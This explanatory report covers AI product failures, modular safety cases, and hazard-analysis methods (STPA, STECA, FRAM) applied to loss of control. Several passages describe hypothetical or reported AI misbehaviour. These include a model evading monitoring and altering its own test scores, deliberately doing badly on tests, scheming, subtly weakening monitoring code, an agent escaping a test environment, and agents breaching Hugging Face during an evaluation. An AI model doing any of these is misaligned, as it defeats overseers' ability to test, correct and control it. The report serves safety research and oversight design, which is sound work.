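The clearest example of an interface failure comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three separate problems, this time caused by changes to the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less. It reversed this on 7 April.
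- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed a bug in this feature on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, then removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic deliberately reduced the reasoning after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it told users about the change. It misjudged what users wanted, a mistake that a company with only one team could also make.

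The bug of 26 March repeatedly cleared Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear that reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but the program went on clearing it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. The repeated clearing also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why other users complained that their usage allowances were running out too fast.

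Anthropic placed the bug "at the intersection" of how Claude Code manages conversations, the service that passes requests to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. The change passed human and automated code reviews, tests of single components and of the whole product, and trials by staff. Those checks were unlikely to catch the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning and happened to hide the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

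Afterwards, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the faulty code, along with related code from other repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a reviewer needed to see more than the changed code, though Anthropic did not report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the related code. Opus 4.6 missed the bug even with that code, so access to the other side of an interface was not enough.

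The most likely gap is again that information wasn't passed on, this time between the code under review and the code it relied on. But a test that resumed an idle session and continued for several turns would also have caught the bug, and the team that wrote the feature knew it existed only to handle idle sessions. So the missing test explains quite well why the bug was released. Experiments unrelated to the feature, rather than the missing test, made the bug so hard to find afterwards.

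The instruction to keep answers short, combined with other changes to the prompt, harmed coding. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong. When Anthropic later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance. A single team could have run that test before release. Anthropic added the instruction because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also affected two older models.

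Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and is giving its automated reviewer access to more repositories. It also promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers and to gradually roll out any changes that might reduce intelligence.

### A habit that passed between models

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality. The company had trained the model to be playful in that mode and unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors containing creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

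OpenAI applied the reward only in Nerdy mode, but the habit also became more common outside it. The company had used its models' answers as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for a later model, GPT-5.5. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

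The habit was funny, but a more harmful one could spread the same way. The gap here was that a change affected more than its makers intended, and this was discovered too late for the next model. A missing test is a less convincing explanation than in the other cases, since few people would think to test for goblins in advance. OpenAI did count them in November, when a safety researcher asked it to, and the level did not seem alarming. A single team could have broken that count down by personality, which might have revealed the source months earlier.

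### What the accounts leave uncertain

| Failure | Time to correction | Likeliest gap | Could one team's missing test explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 5 days | Information not passed on; common cause | Yes |
| Grok's posts | 16 hours, to shutdown | Change that missed the testers | Yes, if one team ran both parts |
| Claude's misdirected requests | 30 days | Information not passed on | Yes |
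| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | Information not passed on | Mostly, but not the slow diagnosis |
| Claude Code's short answers | 4 days | Combined changes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's goblins | About 4 months, to removal of the reward | Change that spread too far | Only in part |

These failures show that changes to AI products can interact in ways that a company's checks miss. They are much weaker evidence that dividing work among teams caused the failures, because no company published a chart of who was responsible for what, and a component of a program does not necessarily correspond to a team.

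The companies also chose what to disclose, and their explanations can change. In its first statement on GPT-4o, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it attributed the problem to several changes that had combined. The later account is more detailed and probably better, but an unforeseen interaction is also easier for a company to admit than a bad decision. Outsiders often have to wait for any explanation. LeadDev pointed out that about seven weeks passed between the first Claude Code change and Anthropic's public account. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open with users.

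Like accident reports, these accounts cover only failures, so they can't show how often such interactions do harm. The harms were also much less severe than those that safety frameworks address. Grok's posts were vile, and sycophancy can hurt people who are already unwell, but in the other cases most users lost time or money or were frustrated.

More serious risks may be harder to detect. User complaints helped expose most of these failures, and the companies could then undo the change, but someone who finds that a model has become better at planning a cyberattack has no reason to complain.

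## When do separate safety-case modules add up to a safe system?

If users' complaints cannot reveal a dangerous ability, a company has to show before release, in its safety case, that the system is safe enough. When different people write the modules of that case, each module can be sound and the system still unsafe, as happened with the legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander. Most of the rules that aircraft engineers have worked out for joining modules carry over to AI, but one requires parts that do not interfere with one another, which are much harder to build inside an AI model.

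### How engineers split a safety case

The method comes largely from Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) addresses a problem with integrated modular avionics, then a new kind of aircraft electronics in which many functions share a set of processors and engineers can move a function from one processor to another. Certification treated an aircraft's electronics as a fixed whole, so each new arrangement would have needed a new safety case. Covering every arrangement in advance would have cost too much. If ten functions can each run on any of five processors, there are 5¹⁰ possible arrangements, or nearly ten million.

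Kelly proposed dividing the safety case along the same lines as the electronics. Engineers who replaced one function could then rewrite its module and leave the others alone, as long as the new module still supplied what the others needed. To let them check this, each module has a published interface that lists:

- the claims it supports;
- the evidence it uses and the conditions it takes for granted, such as how long a flight lasts;
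- the claims that some other module, not yet chosen, will have to support;
- anything it takes from a particular module that already exists.

Kelly drew these modules in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents arguments as diagrams. The main claim is at the top, and smaller claims branch out below it until each rests on evidence. Kelly added a symbol for an "away goal", a claim that one module uses and another supports.

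In one of his diagrams, the top module contains the claim that a system is acceptably safe, broken down into a claim about each of its three functions. Other modules support the claims about two of the functions, and a small diamond marks the third claim as not yet supported. This argument works only if the functions are independent, so the top module also refers to a separate module that contains the argument for their independence. Whoever writes that module has to address how the functions interact.

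GSN is now a community standard. Its 2021 version, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, further developed the notation for modular arguments. Engineers can also record how modules depend on one another in a contract. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) refined Kelly's method after an avionics industry group had tried it in a large case study. Software from the company Adelard includes a symbol for a claim whose contract has not been written yet, so the diagram shows where an agreement is missing.

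At the invented company that added web search, the contracts might have looked like this:

| Module | Relies on | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A checked list of the tools connected to the model | The model has no web access |
| Evaluation | The model has no web access | The model gives amateur hackers little help |
| Safeguards | The model gives amateur hackers little help | Light filters keep the remaining misuse acceptably low |

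Adding search breaks the product module's guarantee. The table shows that the evaluation module then loses its support, and the safeguards module loses its own as a result. But the table helps only if someone reads it. If the product team's launch checklist had covered only speed and privacy, as in the original story, the contracts would have made no difference.

### When modules can be joined

Kelly compared his interfaces to a method for specifying software, in which each part of a program relies on certain conditions and guarantees certain results. In logical terms, module *i* shows:

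> if *A*ᵢ, then *G*ᵢ

Here *A*ᵢ stands for the module's assumptions and *G*ᵢ for its guarantee. The module does not show that *A*ᵢ is true. For example, the evaluation team could prove that the model gives hackers little help *if* it has no web access. If the product team then added search, that statement would still be true but would no longer apply to the product.

A company needs four more things before it can conclude that the whole system is safe:

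- **Support for every assumption.** Each *A*ᵢ must follow from other modules' guarantees or from facts that somebody has checked.
- **No circles.** It must be possible to arrange the modules in an order where each relies only on earlier modules and checked facts.
- **One system.** All the modules must describe the same version of the model, with the same tools, users and operating conditions.
- **An argument about interactions.** Somebody must show that the guarantees together are enough to make the system safe.

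When every assumption has support and none of that support is circular, the modules' guarantees can be established in order. The first module relies only on checked facts, so its guarantee holds. That guarantee may be all the next module needs, and so on to the last. Together, the guarantees establish facts about the parts, but showing that the system is safe also requires the argument about interactions. The Polar Lander's designers lacked one that covered the legs and the software together.

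Separate modules can describe different systems. Suppose the safeguards team assumes that customers will write in English, while the launch team plans to release the product in 40 countries. Each team's module is consistent on its own, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two modules' assumptions.

Even when modules' assumptions agree with one another, they may not match what people do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. Hospital procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give the nurse verbal approval and write the prescription afterwards. If every module of an AI system's safety case assumed that the prescription comes first, the modules would be consistent with one another and with the hospital's rules, but wrong about what staff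 do in some emergencies.

The argument about interactions is easiest to make when engineers have designed the parts to be independent. Bate and Kelly (2003) point out that modular safety arguments require a system designed for properties such as non-interference. An aircraft computer can give each program its own memory and its own share of processing time, so that a fault in one program can't slow down another. An AI company can separate servers, tools and permissions in a similar way, but not a model's abilities. Modules on persuasion and hacking would describe the same neural network, so the argument about interactions has to rest largely on tests of both abilities together.

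A module about a general-purpose model also has to be written before anyone knows all the ways people will use the model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with an electric car motor. A carmaker might fit a motor to each wheel, to each front wheel and the rear axle, or only at the back. Analysing the motor for every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more uses than a motor, so whoever writes its module must either list a great many assumptions or guarantee very little.

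### Two modules that support each other

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can evade the software that monitors it. A model that could do so might also alter its own test scores, so the company writes two modules:

- *Test module:* if the safeguards stop the model from altering its scores, then the scores correctly show that it can't evade monitoring.
- *Safeguard module:* if the model can't evade monitoring, then the safeguards stop it from altering its scores.

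Each module's conclusion supports the other's assumption, so a reviewer who checks only that every assumption has support would approve both. But suppose the model can evade monitoring. It alters its scores to look harmless, and the safeguards team relies on those scores to conclude that nobody needs to worry about altered scores. Both if–then statements are still true, but both conclusions are false. The two modules establish only that their conclusions are either both right or both wrong.

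To break the circle, the company needs to establish one of the conclusions independently. It could run the test on an isolated computer and record the scores on a machine the model cannot reach. The test module would then rely on a fact that an engineer can check, and the safeguard module could rely on the test.

Some arrangements that look circular avoid circularity because each module relies only on an earlier model's guarantee. For example, a company might use last year's model to monitor tests of this year's model, and this year's model to monitor tests of next year's. The argument is sound if people checked the first model without help from AI and every later step also holds. But a mistake at any step undermines every step after it.

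### Adding up small doubts

So far we have assumed that each module is known to be right or wrong, but in practice nobody can be certain. Suppose a safety case has five modules, each with at most a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 5 × 2%, or 10%. This limit holds whether or not the errors are related, because adding the chances can only overcount cases where several modules are wrong at once.

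Now suppose that the modules also depend on six assumptions about their interfaces, such as "the released model is the version we tested". If each assumption has at most a 3% chance of being false, these chances add up to at most 18%, and the limit rises from 10% to 28%. A reviewer who checked only the modules would miss almost two-thirds of that 28%.

The 28% is a ceiling on the chance of at least one error. If the errors were independent and each was as likely as the limits allow, it would be 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.97⁶, or about 25%. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 3%. These figures measure how far a decision-maker can rely on the argument. They are not the chance of an accident, because a system can be safe even if the argument for it is faulty.

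The example also suggests that extra work would help most if it went into checking the assumptions. Making all five modules perfect would still leave a limit of 18%. Checking the six assumptions until each had at most a 0.5% chance of being false would lower the limit to 13%, even if the modules stayed the same. In practice, figures like these are guesses, and the sum leaves out any assumption that nobody wrote down.

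### Three safeguards with one weakness

Errors that happen together do little harm in that calculation and can even help, but they do great harm when they occur in safeguards. Suppose a company protects a model with a filter on requests, a filter on answers and a monitor for suspicious accounts. If each misses 10% of attacks and they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

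But suppose all three use the same AI model to recognise attacks, and in 5% of attacks the attacker uses a disguise that the model can't detect. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other attacks (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). The chance that all three miss an attack is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%.

| | Independent safeguards | Common cause in 5% of attacks |
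|---|---|---|
| One safeguard misses an attack | 10% | 10% |
| A second misses an attack that the first has missed | 10% | 53% |
| All three miss an attack | 0.1% | 5% |
| All four miss it, if the company adds another of the same kind | 0.01% | 5% |

When one disguise can fool all three safeguards, about 50 times as many attacks get through as when the safeguards fail independently. Three teams that tested their own safeguards separately would not notice, because each would report a 10% miss rate in either case. To detect the difference, they would have to run the same attacks against all three safeguards. With 200 attacks, they should expect about ten to get through if there is a common cause, and probably none if there isn't. A fourth safeguard would be almost useless unless it could recognise the disguise.

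Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that a safety case for a very advanced model might rest on the judgement of a trustworthy AI adviser. McDermid and colleagues think this kind of argument is especially likely to suffer from shared failures, unless the adviser is a different model trained on different data. Two models that learned from the same data will probably have similar weaknesses, even if different companies built them.

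### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A group of outsiders published a critical review of it in April 2026. Six people worked on the review, each for about a day a week over three months (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). The paper's affiliations are SaferAI; City St George's, University of London; and the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce.

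The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, a member of the group, had helped to devise. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, drew their own model of the system and worked out ways in which it could cause severe harm. Finally, they weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was not safe to use. This is a good way to correct for a developer's bias towards its own product, but it makes their report closer to a one-sided argument than a balanced judgement.

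DeepMind's argument rests on two claims. The first is that a scheming model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, which means knowing its own circumstances and how to use that knowledge. The second, based on tests, is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, Gemini cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

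DeepMind's safety case raises the same questions about assumptions, although DeepMind did not divide it into modules for separate teams. Its claim about stealth relies on people overseeing the model at least as well as companies oversee their employees. Barrett and colleagues found that the case asserted this without evidence. In a modular case, this assumption would appear as a claim that someone still had to support.

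The reviewers' first complaint was about the safety case's scope. DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its argument covered only scheming. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Another team could not safely rely on this guarantee because it would not know what was covered.

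The reviewers also found **no model of the system**. They drew one with eleven components, including memory, tools, access rules, monitors and the people who approve the model's work, and said DeepMind's tests examined only the language model at the centre. The other components could make up for abilities that the model lacks. For example, if a prompt describes how the model's work is monitored, the model doesn't need to work that out. Software that links many harmless-looking steps could also produce a stealthy attack that the model could not have managed alone. In the web-search example, the company made the same mistake when it tested the model and then released a larger system.

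The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case covered the combined risk of a person misusing a model that is also scheming. They point out that a combination of misuse and misalignment falls outside both categories in DeepMind's safety framework, as the hypothetical blackout would. If separate teams wrote the safety cases for misuse and scheming, each could reasonably think the other had covered the combination.

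The reviewers also warned that human oversight could come to depend partly on the model it is supposed to control. They said DeepMind uses Gemini models to write and review code, including code for monitoring and safety tests. A misaligned model could weaken that code slightly, and its more capable successor would then face easier tests and poorer monitoring. The reviewers judged the plausibility of this to be low to moderate, but rising.

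The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness. Nine set the same basic problem, in which the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as roughly three distinct tests. Treating them as eleven independent pieces of evidence would be the same mistake as treating three safeguards with a shared weakness as three separate barriers.

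The reviewers' historical examples are less convincing. To show that people can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, they cite two software failures. A 2012 error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million, and a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. Both events were also accidents, so they count against DeepMind's broad headline claim more than against its narrower argument about scheming.

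In one of the reviewers' hypothetical scenarios, a researcher tests an AI agent in a badly configured environment with internet access, and the agent escapes. The reviewers argued that this could happen even if the model had neither stealth nor situational awareness. Three months later, OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, in which agents in one of its internal evaluations had breached Hugging Face. The incident shows that an internal test can cause harm outside the company, which is a reason to define "internal deployment" carefully. It does not show that DeepMind's safety case was wrong about Gemini, because it involved another company's models.

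### Was it meant to support a decision?

How much these criticisms matter depends on what DeepMind used the case for, which Barrett and colleagues could not determine. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, which suggests that it played a role in the decision to release the model. But a later version of DeepMind's safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been a research exercise.

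The reviewers judged the safety case by the very demanding standards for a real deployment decision. They note that safety engineers typically want evidence that the chance of a severe failure is around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. No AI developer could run that many, and a research paper should not have to. But if a company used the case to approve a release, the missing definitions would matter a great deal, and they would have been easy to supply.

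DeepMind clarified its headline claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company. The reviewers list 20 objections to the argument's logic and credit DeepMind's own paper with raising ten of them, including that AI agents may act too fast for human overseers and that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. But they say a finished safety case should resolve such objections or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

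They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, and considered the shortcomings typical of the field. Companies that publish nothing escape this kind of scrutiny, so the criticism isn't evidence that DeepMind's case was worse than its competitors' unpublished reasoning.

One round of the review took about four person-months, which is slow for an industry that releases models every few months. But the reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, before the structured analysis began. A company with little time could therefore ask a few outsiders to read a case independently for a day or two, then limit the longer review to the points they raise.

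### One case for the whole life of a model

A month before that review appeared, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at York, criticised AI safety cases more generally. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name from older industries without much of the method. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification no longer holds if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries use.

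Their main objection is that AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is ready for release. Such a case tends to argue that a model is safe because testers found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but they base their confidence mainly on their design decisions. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a training method that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

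Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate safety cases for each stage of development, such as a "pretraining safety case" for the first stage of training. Decisions at one stage change how much work remains for the next. If developers can't remove all the information about weapons from the training data, for example, later training has to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and filters have to catch what that training misses. A team that wrote a case for only one stage could not judge whether the other stages would compensate for that stage's weaknesses. The York researchers want a single case that runs from the start of development until the model's retirement, with a named risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

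A practical difficulty with this proposal is that a company must decide whether to start training before it has any evidence about the finished model, so someone has to approve an early version of the safety case. A single case could still work if the company kept updating it, but at each decision it would look much like a separate case for that stage. The difference would be that one person remained responsible for the links between stages.

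Their own worked example also contains an interface. Its main claim, that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe, splits into one branch for weapons of mass destruction and another for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Each branch covers development, deployment and the period afterwards together, but the example treats the two hazards separately. A model that deceives its testers might also hide what it knows about weapons, so anyone who used this layout would need to connect the branches.

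Some critics would rather do without safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing one distorts people's thinking and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who discuss his view, answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod's safety case supports both sides, since it had become paperwork but could have revealed the danger if prepared properly. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible.

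### Joining the model to its uses

Developers of general-purpose models usually ask what a model can do, whatever its use. Engineers in older industries ask what could go wrong in a particular use, such as steering a ship. McDermid and colleagues call these approaches *upstream* and *downstream* safety. Each needs the other, because a hospital can't test a language model for every dangerous ability, and the model's developer doesn't know how the hospital's nurses work.

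The York group's proposal for connecting the two is the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, a set of GSN modules. The top module is an argument about ethics, which covers the trade-offs between safety and other values such as privacy and fairness. It rests on one or more modules about complete systems, including the people who use them. Each of these rests on modules about the AI models inside, some built for one purpose and others general-purpose. When developers adapt a general-purpose model to a particular task, a link can connect the adapted model's module to the original's.

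Habli and colleagues illustrate the connection between system and model with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient. The first version recommended a sudden change in 35% of cases, while doctors made one in only 3% of the same cases. The developers then changed the information the model received and penalised sudden changes during training, which reduced the 35% to 8%.

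A fact about patients had become a requirement for the model, and the test result went back to the people responsible for treatment. Without this exchange, the model's developers might not have known that sudden changes mattered. It remains unclear whether the system is safe, however, because 8% is more than twice the doctors' rate. The module about the whole system would need to include a justification for the difference or another protection, such as requiring a doctor to confirm large changes.

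A dangerous ability in a general-purpose model creates a different problem, because it affects every product that uses the model. McDermid and colleagues compare such abilities to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Safety cases that share a module can also fail together. Suppose the safety cases for 100 products rely on one module about the same model, and that module has a 2% chance of being wrong. On average, two cases would fail, the same as if each had its own module with a 2% chance of error. But separate modules would usually lead to a few scattered failures, while the shared module has a 2% chance of making all 100 cases fail at once and otherwise causes no failures.

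The York researchers want model developers to tell engineers the general ways their models go wrong, so that the engineers can ask what each would mean in a particular use. For example, a model may do badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. Engineers working on a self-driving car could then ask whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to cause a dangerous mistake. Sharing these failures would give downstream companies some of the information that the Code's documentation form leaves out.

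The proposals are still a long way from a finished safety case for an advanced model. The BIG argument is a template whose modules users have to fill in, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies on real AI systems. McDermid and colleagues add that engineers do most traditional safety analysis by hand, which would be impossible for models that have so many uses and change so quickly. They suggest using AI to help search for failures. That might be necessary, but a model searching for failures in a product built on that same model could overlook its own weaknesses.

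Regulators would have to connect their work as well. A maritime authority can judge whether a ship should use AI to plan its route, but it lacks the legal powers and staff to investigate the underlying model's effects elsewhere. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators should advise such authorities and watch for failures that span more than one authority's remit, such as the booking systems for every form of transport going down at once. The authorities would in turn report problems of wider concern, which would require a maritime inspector, for example, to recognise that a fault on one ship might also matter to hospitals and banks.

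## How can these gaps be found before something goes wrong?

Engineers have several formal ways to look for hazards in a design before anyone uses it. Two of the most common focus on failures. To draw a fault tree, an engineer starts with an accident, such as a train door opening between stations, and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer goes through the parts one at a time, lists how each could fail and traces the effects.

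Neither method would easily have exposed the danger at the hypothetical AI company that added web search, because the model, the search tool and the filters all worked. An engineer could have written "filters chosen for a model without web access" into a fault tree, but only if she had already thought of it. Analysts who use one of three newer methods (STPA, STECA or FRAM) are more likely to think of it, because they examine how people and machines depend on one another whether or not anything breaks.

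### STPA: from losses to causes

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide it into four steps in a handbook for new users.

The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but a wind blowing towards the nearest city is not, because engineers cannot control it. For the AI company, the loss might be serious damage from a cyberattack that its product assisted. The hazard would be that the product gives more help with hacking than its safeguards can contain.

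Leveson and Thomas advise against naming parts of the system at this stage, since analysts who write "filter failure" can easily overlook other causes. They also suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite, in this case that the product must never give more help than its safeguards can contain. A further constraint is that if this happens anyway, the company must detect the problem and limit the damage.

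In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback they get in return. At the AI company, the safeguards team relies on the evaluation team's results to decide how strong to make its filters. The product team decides which tools the model can use. An accurate diagram would have no line from the product team to either of the other teams.

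In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and work out when it would be unsafe in any of STAMP's four ways. "Strengthen the filters" is unsafe to omit once the model has web search, and unsafe to delay until a month after the launch. "Connect web search" is unsafe to give before the filters are ready. The analysts record the circumstances because hardly any command is unsafe in every situation.

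Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe command could come about or how a safe one could have no effect. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe four questions that take an analyst around the whole control loop. For the filters, these could lead to four scenarios:

- The safeguards team knows about web search but wrongly judges that it makes no difference.
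- Nobody tells the team about web search until after the launch.
- The team orders stronger filters, but an engineer installs them on only some of the servers.
- The stronger filters run everywhere but do not recognise dangerous answers based on web pages.

In the original story, nobody told the team. A company that responded by requiring an email about every new tool would still be exposed to the other three scenarios.

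### STECA: reading the plan

STPA works best on a fairly detailed design, but STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is for projects that have only a written plan. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) tests STECA on a US plan for aircraft to follow agreed paths that set their position at each moment of the flight.

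The analyst begins with hazards, as in STPA, then goes through the plan passage by passage, noting who or what is acting and which role it plays: giving commands, carrying them out, being controlled or reporting back. She puts her notes into a diagram and checks it for three kinds of problem.

The first step is to look for missing or conflicting responsibilities. Under the plan, air traffic controllers had to keep aircraft apart and also keep each aircraft on its agreed path. Those duties conflict if the agreed path leads towards another aircraft. Fleming and Leveson therefore proposed a rule that separation comes first, and that a separation warning should be more prominent on the screen than one about leaving the path.

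Her next check is whether any control loop lacks feedback, a suitable goal or a way to act. Her last check is for poor coordination. The plan let both air traffic controllers and an airline's operations staff negotiate paths for the same aircraft, so a crew might receive two different instructions. One remedy was to forbid the two negotiations from overlapping. Another was to exclude the airline's staff from negotiations once a flight was active.

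An earlier, conventional analysis of the same plan gave "Human error" as the cause of one hazard and recommended "extensive testing" for software errors. STECA produced much more specific advice. But Fleming and Leveson developed STECA and selected the examples, and a more detailed list is not necessarily more complete.

An AI company could apply STECA to a release plan. Sentences in the passive voice are a good place to start. For example, "Filters will be updated as needed" contains a command but leaves out who gives it and how that person learns that an update is needed.

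### FRAM: when ordinary variation adds up

Sometimes small variations in people's work combine to cause harm, even when the plan is sound and everyone follows it reasonably well. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to find such combinations.

An analyst lists the activities that make up the work and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. She links the activities wherever the output of one affects another, and describes how much each output normally varies in quality and timing. She then considers what would happen if several activities were at the poor end of their normal range at the same time.

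At a company where AI agents write software and people review it, a reviewer with eight hours for 40 changes has 12 minutes for each. If agents raise the number to 160, she has three. A developer then gives an agent a vague request. The agent writes subtly flawed code and a persuasive explanation of it, and the reviewer has time to read little more than the explanation. The monitoring system flags the session only after the code is in use. Each of these things happens every week without harm, and no one has broken a rule.

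FRAM depends on knowing how people work in practice, which often differs from what the manual describes, so an analyst needs to watch them or at least talk to them.

### Three methods applied to an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues used all three methods in June 2026 to study AI agents that write code inside the company that develops them. They wanted to know how people might lose the ability to check, reverse or stop an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They constructed a generic developer from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with system cards, risk reports, research and the relevant Californian and EU law.

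No company publishes a single plan of the kind STECA requires, so they wrote one from these sources. They turned it into a control structure with 15 controllers and 21 rows. Each row records who controls what and how feedback returns. They entered "absent" instead of guessing when the sources did not mention something the arrangement needed.

This produced about 50 findings. The public sources described day-to-day controls, such as code review and monitoring, in some detail, but had much less on who maintains the policies behind them. Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

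- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires;
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker one, if confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The sources also described four safeguards that enforce a policy, but didn't identify who writes that policy. One is the list of commands an agent may run without asking. Reviewers check each change separately, so if the company made 100 small exceptions to its policies, each could look reasonable, and nobody would be responsible for noticing how much the exceptions had loosened the policies overall.

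The third pattern concerns the power to deploy a model. A senior safety officer could allow temporary internal use before a full audit, but Carlucci and colleagues found no one with matching authority to narrow a model's use. Their table weakens this finding, because in another row the same officer has power to "authorise or restrict" deployment. A smaller but still important gap remains, since no source named anyone to restrict a model already in use.

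These are gaps in what companies publish. The researchers acknowledge that a company may well have an owner for each of the four actions without mentioning it. Dario Amodei's pause on new general releases at Anthropic in November shows that someone there can hold models back from the public, but it does not show who would restrict the company's own use of them.

The researchers used STPA to define six losses and eight hazards, then wrote about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into 35 types. One of the hazards is that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities, which is what happened at the web-search company. Two of the scenario types also fit that case. In one, a controller acts on outdated information. In the other, each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem.

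FRAM led to four patterns in which a well-designed system could gradually or suddenly get worse:

- The same pressures loosen permissions, monitoring and review together, so the safeguards weaken at the same time.
- The company upgrades its model overnight, while the monitoring remains adjusted to the old one.
- Agents write more and more of the code and tests, which then become the standard for judging their later work.
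- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation first and checks the code against it, instead of judging the code independently.

The researchers discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software-quality problem. This makes the remaining four more credible, but nobody has yet checked them against practice. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, so their FRAM analysis describes how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, so it would not cover a scheming model.

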